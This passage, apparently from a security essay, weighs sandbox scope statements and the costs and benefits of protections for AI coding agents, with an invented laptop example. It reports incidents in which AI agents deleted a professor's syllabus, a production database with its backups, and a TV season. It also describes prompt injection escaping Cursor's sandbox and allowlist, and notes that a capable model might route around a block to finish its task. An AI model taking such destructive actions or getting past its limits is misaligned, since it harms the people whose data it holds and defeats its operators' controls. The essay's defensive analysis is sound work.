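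Claude-sandbox does well on the third question. At first, Claude could reach other machines on the internal network, and the makers treated this as out of scope. Some users work in laboratories, where motion controllers may still have default passwords, so a manipulated agent could have set equipment moving. The tool has blocked internal addresses by default since 18 June 2026. The makers moved the threat into scope and explained why in the threat model, where an operator who had relied on the old version could find the explanation.

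### Cursor's changes of position

In 2025, the security company HiddenLayer found a way to bypass Cursor's allowlist of commands that can run without approval. Cursor fixed the flaw. In a reply published in HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), it described the allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary", warned that prompt injection might bypass it and recommended the sandbox instead. Cursor could fairly exclude the allowlist from its security boundary because it offered users a stronger alternative.

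Three months later, researchers reported that injected text could get out of the sandbox. Ravia (2026), in *DuneSlide*, gives this timeline for the two flaws that his team at Cato AI Labs had found:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Cato reported both flaws |
| 23 February | Cursor rejected them because its threat model didn't cover misuse of tool servers |
| 26 February | Cato appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports |
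| 2 April | Cursor released version 3.0, which fixed both |
| 5 June | The flaws received official identifiers and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 |

This is the finder's account. The statement Cursor later published about its scope concerns a different report. If the account is right, the rejection failed the first two tests, because a sandbox can stop injected text that arrives through a tool server, and Cursor had recommended its sandbox for protection against injection. To its credit, Cursor's security team reconsidered within days.

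Cursor has itself confirmed a similar change in the other case. The security company Mindgard had reported that opening a project on Windows could run a malicious program hidden in the project's main folder. In July 2026, The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reported that Cursor had declined to treat this as its problem. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* explains that the company works under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide what to bring into their environment. Issues that depend on malicious content already being there generally fall outside its bug bounty, the programme that pays people for finding flaws. The company apologised only for replying slowly. In August it added an update saying that it had fixed the problem and that Cursor no longer looks for the program in the folder the user has opened.

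A maker should publish separate rules for which reports it pays for and which flaws it repairs. It can decline to pay a bounty for a report and still repair the flaw, as Cursor did here. But if the bounty rules are the only published statement about a type of attack, users will assume they define what the sandbox is meant to protect against.

The fix also shows that the exclusion wasn't necessary, since Cursor only had to look for a common program in a safer place. And it was hard for customers to take on the responsibility that Cursor wanted to share. Cursor referred those who handle risky projects to Workspace Trust, a feature it shares with VS Code. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, this feature is off by default, its restricted mode breaks the AI features, and people with untrusted projects should "use a basic text editor instead".

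Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that shared responsibility requires a trust boundary that users can see. This seems right. The developer can take responsibility for a decision the product presents to her, but here the default settings presented no such decision.

Cursor changed its software in both cases, but the August update did not change the original explanation of its scope. Cursor handled another report that summer similarly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed a flaw found by a company called Manifold but did not publish an advisory, although it had published two for similar flaws before. Manifold objected that people still running the affected version would learn about the flaw through an advisory.

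Quiet repairs are better than none, but someone who reads Cursor's stated position still can't tell whether the company will fix the next flaw of this kind, which is the main thing a scope statement should make clear.

### What European law will require

Makers who sell in the European Union will soon have to publish much of this information. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software products, and its Annex II (reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu) lists what makers must tell users. They must describe the product's intended purpose, its security properties and the security environment they provide, and say when security support will end. They must also disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, whether in normal use or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

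The rule on misuse could matter a great deal for agents, because people approve commands without reading them and open projects by strangers. After the experiments and incidents of the past two years, no maker could easily call either unforeseeable. A maker could still decline to promise protection against malicious projects, but it would probably have to warn users about them. The Act's definition of intended purpose also takes promotional material into account, so a maker that advertises full isolation may find it harder to argue later that it intended only to prevent accidents.

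Annex II doesn't expressly require the maker to explain why it excluded a particular attacker or what happens if a protection can't start. A statement could therefore comply with the law and still omit information the developer needs.

The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties, including those in Annex II, apply only from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

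The Act covers free software if somebody supplies it as part of a business. An agent that costs nothing to download but runs on a paid model would normally be covered. Open-source software is exempt if its makers don't earn money from it, so a guard that volunteers write and give away would probably fall outside the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, and the Act's fines don't apply to them.

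### A model statement for the example laptop

Even an exempt volunteer can write a good scope statement, because it doesn't have to be long. Many products instead have something like this invented example:

> Our secure sandbox protects your files and credentials, so you can let your agent work with confidence. It uses strong isolation to defend against a wide range of threats. No security tool is perfect, and users are responsible for following best practices.

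The developer can't use it to decide anything, although nothing in it is clearly false. It doesn't say whether "your files" includes the project, or whether the threats include malware. The last sentence protects the maker from blame for any failure, but doesn't name one that the developer could prevent.

The version below covers all seven items in about 120 words. A maker could publish it only if the default settings made it true. The makers of Claude Code, Codex and Zed couldn't publish it as it stands, because all three products let sandboxed commands read the SSH key by default. They would have to change either its second sentence or their products.

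> This sandbox protects your photos, SSH key and cloud token from mistaken commands and from an agent following a stranger's instructions. By default, the agent can't reach any of them, can change only the project folder, and can connect only to sites you list. It can still damage the project, send the project's contents to a listed site, or leave code there that harms you when you run it. We assume your operating system is up to date and your account has no malware, because malware could reach your photos, key and token without the agent. If the sandbox can't start, the agent doesn't run. If an agent gets past these limits without your permission, we will fix the flaw and tell you.

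## Which protections are worth building

The maker of a sandbox has to build and maintain every protection promised in its scope statement, and the developer has to set each one up and live with its interruptions. Neither has time for all of them, so they need a way to decide which ones come first.

### A rule for comparing protections

Companies often value a security measure by the losses it prevents. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* traces the usual method to 1979 guidance from the US National Bureau of Standards. An analyst multiplies the cost of each kind of incident by the number expected in a year, then adds up the results. Schneier's *Security ROI* (2008) gives the example of a shop with a 10% chance each year of a $10,000 robbery. Its expected loss is $1,000 a year, so a measure that cuts the chance by 40% is worth at most $400 a year.

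For a personal agent, the calculation has one term for each source of harm:

yearly value = sum of (events per year × loss per event × share prevented) − yearly cost

A protection is worth having if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues use the same test in *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security* and point out that the drawbacks include the effect on users as well as the price. For an agent, the drawbacks are mostly permission prompts, broken tools and work the agent can no longer do. Anthropic's engineers argue that the drawbacks of restricting agents grow as agents take on jobs that once needed a person or a team.

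The share of losses a new protection prevents should count only losses that the existing protections would have let through. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this rule strictly in a framework for companies deciding how much authority to give an AI system. When one check follows another, the framework credits the second only for catching attempts that got past the first.

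### The example laptop in dollars

All the rates, losses, shares and costs in this example are invented. Suppose slips happen 0.5 times a year and cost the developer $4,000 each. An outsider manipulates her agent 0.02 times a year, at $20,000 each time, and a same-user attacker gets in 0.01 times a year, at $30,000. Her expected loss without any protection is

0.5 × $4,000 + 0.02 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $2,000 + $400 + $300 = $2,700 a year.

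Suppose also that half of the $2,000 loss from slips comes from losing files outside the workspace, such as the photos. The other half comes from losing unsaved work inside it and from mistakes on cloud services. The table shows the share of each loss that each protection would prevent on its own. The costs include her time, valued at $50 an hour.

| Protection | Slips outside the workspace ($1,000) | Other slips ($1,000) | Manipulated model ($400) | Same-user attacker ($300) | Yearly cost |
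|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command blocklist | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% | $100 |
| Process sandbox | 90% | 0% | 75% | 0% | $300 |
| Off-machine versioned backups | 90% | 40% | 10% | 20% | $150 |
| Narrow tokens | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | $100 |
| Separate machine | 90% | 0% | 80% | 30% | $800 |
| Encrypted sandbox settings, readable key | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $50 |

The blocklist scores only 60% on slips outside the workspace because it misses deletions inside scripts. Alderson imagines an agent that runs low on disk space and clears the home folder through a test it is allowed to run.

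In this example, the sandbox's strict settings hide the SSH key and the cloud token. They prevent only three quarters of the losses from a manipulated model, because the model can still send the project to an allowed site or leave harmful code in the workspace. The separate machine helps against some same-user attackers because malicious packages that the agent installs there can't reach the laptop. Its cost is $300 of the purchase price and ten hours of upkeep a year.

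Backups on their own prevent $900 + $400 + $40 + $60 = $1,400 of losses a year and cost $150, so they are worth $1,250 a year. The next table shows the net value of each protection on its own, to someone who already has a sandbox, and if both kinds of attack were ten times as frequent.

| Protection | On its own | Added to a sandbox | On its own, ten times the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-machine versioned backups | $1,250 | $410 | $2,150 |
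| Command blocklist | $1,000 | $460 | $1,000 |
| Process sandbox | $900 | Already there | $3,600 |
| Separate machine | $510 | −$540 | $4,200 |
| Narrow tokens | $450 | $330 | $2,700 |
| Encrypted sandbox settings, readable key | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |

### Why the order matters

On its own, the blocklist prevents $600 of losses outside the workspace and $500 elsewhere. Once the developer has a sandbox, only $100 of the losses outside the workspace remain, and the blocklist prevents 60% of that, or $60. Its value falls from $1,000 to $460.

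Likewise, if she installs the blocklist first, adding the sandbox is worth $360 instead of $900. Both together are worth $1,360 in either order, so the order only changes how much of that value is attributed to each tool. A maker that tests its tool on an unprotected laptop will overstate what the tool adds for most users.

This calculation assumes that the blocklist catches slips the sandbox misses as often as it catches slips in general, but it may catch them less often. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, for example, testers did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than on dangerous commands in general.

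NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* goes further, arguing that limits in the operating system "should make command-level blocks redundant", except as a backup in case the sandbox is badly configured. The guidance covers prompt injection and leaves the model's own mistakes to the user. It is right about prompt injection, since the blocklist is credited with no value against a manipulated model. But most of the blocklist's remaining $460 in value comes from stopping mistakes inside the workspace and on cloud services, which the sandbox doesn't prevent.

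The developer can rank the protections by choosing the most valuable one, recalculating the value of the rest, and choosing again. She would start with backups, then add narrow tokens, worth another $296 a year, and the blocklist, worth another $170. By then the sandbox would prevent only $198 of losses and cost $300, so on these figures she would stop.

But the $300 doesn't account for the time a sandbox saves by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut them by 84%. Suppose she gets 20 prompts a day over 250 working days and spends five seconds on each prompt. The sandbox would spare her 4,200 prompts a year, saving nearly six hours, or about $290. That lowers its net cost to about $10, so adding it after the other protections is worth about $190 a year.

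If she already uses auto mode, she sees few prompts, so the sandbox saves her little by removing them. It is then worthwhile only if an outsider manipulates her agent more often than about once in 31 years, and the example assumes once in 50. Nobody can estimate the rate that closely, and a small error could make the sandbox worthwhile, so she should probably keep it.

### If attacks were ten times as frequent

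With ten times as many attacks, the expected loss rises from $2,700 to $9,000 a year, and the share caused by slips falls from 74% to 22%. The separate machine moves from fourth place to first, and the blocklist drops from second to fifth. The blocklist prevents as much loss as before, but the other useful protections now prevent more.

Two people could therefore agree on what every protection does and still recommend different ones.

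But the ranking overstates the value of a separate machine because it compares each protection on its own. Suppose the developer already has the cheaper protections (backups, tokens, blocklist and sandbox). At the original attack rates, adding a separate machine loses her about $700 a year. With ten times the attacks, the assumption that most favours a separate machine, adding one gains her only about $140.

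### How far to trust the shares

A maker can measure some of these shares, but a small test leaves the true share uncertain. Srivastava would count only the lower end of the range that the test supports. If the sandbox stopped 15 of 20 realistic attacks, the measured share would be 75%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound would be about 54%. The maker would then count the sandbox as preventing about $218 of the $400 from a manipulated model, instead of $300.

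The shares can also change as people use agents more. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, a company can review 600 refunds a day and catches 85% of the bad ones it reviews. At 300 refunds a day, it reviews them all. At 1,644, the same reviewers catch only about 31% of the bad refunds because most go unreviewed. An operator who carefully checks every command from one agent would have the same problem with five, but a sandbox's limits don't depend on the operator's attention.

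### Encrypted settings with a readable key

Some protections, such as encrypting the sandbox's settings, look stronger than they are. Suppose a tool encrypts the file that lists which folders and sites the agent may use, and keeps the key in the developer's home folder so that it can read the settings at startup. Malware in the developer's account can read the key too, so it can decrypt the settings, change them and encrypt them again, and the tool will accept the result.

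Even perfect encryption wouldn't help here, because malware can copy the SSH key without touching the settings.

The encryption therefore prevents none of the attacks by a same-user attacker, however common they are. It also does little against the agent itself, because an unconfined agent can read the key too, and a simple write limit already keeps a sandboxed one from changing the settings.

### Backups as a protection

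Backups come first in the example because they can restore a file no matter who deleted it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes prevention controls, which make failures less frequent, from recovery controls, which limit the damage. Makers of agent sandboxes tend to think about prevention, but recovery may matter more for a family's photos.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted a year of William Baude's constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

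An agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had failed, so the team had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage. The channel blamed "the human factor" and not AI, which is fair as far as the backup is concerned.

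A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. If there is a 10% chance that the developer's backup has stopped working without her noticing, the expected losses it prevents fall from $1,400 to $1,260 a year. Spending an hour each year on a test restore costs her $50 and could recover most of that $140 difference.

The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent can reach her external drive whenever it is plugged in. A folder that syncs to an online service isn't enough by itself, since the service copies deletions as well as edits. She needs a service that keeps old versions, preferably one where the login stored on her laptop can add copies but can't delete them. If that login could delete copies, malware in her account could delete the backup along with the originals.

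The agent that wiped PocketOS's database in April appeared to have deleted the backups too. Railway, which hosted the database, kept separate copies elsewhere for disasters and recovered all the customer's data. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) explains that the company's website already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, but programs using its API, the interface for software, could delete a volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

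Any service that stores people's data can add a delay like this with little effort. It protects against both confused and manipulated models, provided that the model can't skip it and the owner notices in time.

Railway also found that the agent had used a token covering the customer's entire account. A narrower token was available, but the page for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. A maker can therefore go beyond offering narrow tokens by making them the default, so that the operator gets broader access only by asking for it.

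In the example, backups reduce the losses from a manipulated model by only 10%, because those losses come mostly from theft and a backup can't make a stolen file private again.

### What each protection can claim

Percentages are useful for choosing between protections, but a maker's scope statement needs something simpler, so the table below uses three labels. "Stops" means the protection reliably prevents the named harm when the operator has set it up properly. "Reduces" means it prevents some of the harm but leaves known gaps. "No claim" means the maker shouldn't promise anything.

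| Protection and the harm it covers | Operator's mistake | Model's mistake | Manipulated model | Same-user attacker | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command blocklist: destructive commands | Reduces | Reduces | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Process sandbox: access to files outside the allowed folders | Reduces | Stops | Stops | No claim | No claim |
| Off-machine versioned backups: permanent loss of saved files | Stops | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
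| Narrow tokens: misuse of online accounts | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Separate machine: the agent's access to the laptop's files | Reduces | Stops | Stops | Reduces | No claim |
| Encrypted sandbox settings, readable key: changes to the settings | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |

The sandbox prevents some of the operator's own mistakes but not all of them, because she can still allow the wrong folder or approve an exception. Backups and narrow tokens are the only protections here that still help when an attacker has administrator rights on the laptop, because another company's servers enforce them. However, the attacker may still be able to steal her login to those services.

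*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which proposes a way to reconstruct AI-caused losses for insurers, uses a similar standard. It accepts technical limits as evidence that an agent was under control, but treats human approval as partial evidence at most. A written instruction doesn't count if the agent still has the tools and credentials to do what the instruction forbids.

### Rules for choosing

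Protections that help against several sources of harm should come first, because they stay useful even if the guesses about attacks are wrong. On their own, backups would be worth $1,150 a year to the developer if nobody attacked her, and $2,150 with ten times the attacks. Over the same range, the sandbox's value goes from $600 to $3,600. The sandbox may be the better purchase, but she would need to know more about her attackers to be confident of that.

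Makers should also keep simple guards against common mistakes, even after they have built something stronger. The blocklist is worth keeping even if an attacker could get past it, because it takes the developer only two hours a year and catches mistakes in the workspace that the sandbox allows.

For the same reason, hardening a guardrail against its owner makes little sense. If she overrides the blocklist 30 times a year and the maker replaces a ten-second confirmation with a five-minute procedure, she loses about two and a half hours, worth $120. That lowers the blocklist's value alongside a sandbox from $460 to $340. The longer procedure doesn't stop any attackers, and she might remove the tool altogether.

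If an operator is concerned about an attacker the tool isn't meant to stop, she needs to change the setup rather than add more checks to the same account. With ten times as many attacks and the four cheaper protections in place, the developer would still expect to lose about $2,430 a year. Nearly 70% of that would come from the same-user attacker, and neither the sandbox nor the blocklist can reduce those losses.

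Moving the agent to another machine would help protect against malicious packages it installs, but it may be better to move the user's sensitive data and credentials instead. For example, a user who holds a key to a client's servers could keep it in hardware, or use it only on a computer where she never installs packages or runs an agent.

A maker also has to count the cost of developing and maintaining a protection. If that comes to $100,000 a year, the protection has to be worth $100 a year to each of 1,000 users, but only $1 to each of 100,000. A large company can therefore sensibly build defences that would be a waste of time for a few volunteers. The encrypted settings aren't worthwhile for any number of users, because they don't benefit any of them.

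### Rare losses that cost a great deal

Soo Hoo notes that a single yearly figure can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones. The developer's slips cost her $4,000 every two years, or $2,000 a year. A 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000 also averages $2,000 a year, but she could absorb a $4,000 loss, while losing $200,000 might ruin her.

The photos have the same problem, because no amount of money replaces them. After installing a sandbox, she would find the blocklist worth $50 a year more than backups. But adding it before backups would be unwise, because an accident that got past both the sandbox and the blocklist would destroy the photos for good. She should first protect whatever she couldn't bear to lose, and use the formula for the rest.

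The arithmetic is also unreliable for rare events. Schneier describes a company that puts the cost of an embarrassing security failure at $20 million and its yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, which justifies spending $2,000. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 can justify spending $20,000, and neither has the data to prove the other wrong. Schneier advises readers to distrust such analyses from people with something to sell and to treat the results only as a general guide.

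If the developer waited three years and saw no manipulated-model events, she would learn little about how often they happen, even if she could be sure of noticing a theft. If they happen 0.02 times a year, she has about a 94% chance of three years without one. If they happen ten times as often, she still has about a 51% chance.

### Harm to other people

The $2,700 covers only the developer's losses, but an agent's mistakes can harm other people more than they harm its operator. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the deletion at PocketOS also disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on its software and had no say in which token the agent could find.

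American negligence law has a test for which precautions people should take. Soo Hoo cites a 1947 case in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. On this test, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden would have been less than the harm it was expected to prevent. That includes harm to strangers, even if the person who skipped the precaution would have suffered none of it.

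Suppose the developer's SSH key opens a client's server, and that its theft by either kind of attacker would cost the client $100,000. At the original rates, the client's expected loss is 0.03 × $100,000 = $3,000 a year, more than all the developer's own losses. If the shares in the example also apply to the client's losses, the value of narrow credentials rises from $450 to $1,550 a year, and the value of the sandbox from $900 to $2,400. A developer who counts only her own losses will therefore spend too little on the protections her client needs.

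Sandbox makers can't know whose data is on each laptop, so they have a reason to set stricter defaults than the typical operator would choose. An operator can relax a limit when she knows that doing so won't harm anyone else.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers look for weak places, so the number of attacks can depend on how well a system is protected. The formula leaves this out and treats attacks like storms, which don't become more likely when a roof is weakened. Pieters and colleagues explain that a protection can therefore achieve more than its measured share if attackers give up, or less if they switch to another method.

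In the example, the sandbox stops 75% of the losses from a manipulated model. If a third of the attackers it blocks succeed instead by leaving harmful code in the workspace, it stops only 50%, and the benefit falls from $300 to $200 a year. A model that has only made a mistake won't try another method when blocked, but a capable model trying to finish its task might.

Protections that work only some of the time also become less effective as an attacker keeps trying. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. A maker that uses 87% in the formula is assuming that attackers will make no more than 150 queries.

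Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that the best defence can change when the attacker adapts. In their example, an attacker can attempt only one of two attacks, the first with a 30% chance of succeeding and the second with a 60% chance. An analyst who treats these chances as fixed expects the second attack and spends the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the second attack would work, he will use the first whenever the second would fail. Dividing the budget between the two then saves about 7% more lives.

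One recommended rule is to consider a range of plausible attack probabilities and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. This is sensible when the worst case is a disaster, but it can be expensive on a personal laptop. If the developer thinks attacks could be up to ten times as frequent as in the example, under this rule she should add the separate machine to her other protections. She would lose about $700 a year if attacks stayed rare and gain about $140 if they didn't. That is a poor bargain if she is protecting her own projects, but a much better one if the key on her laptop gives access to a client's server.
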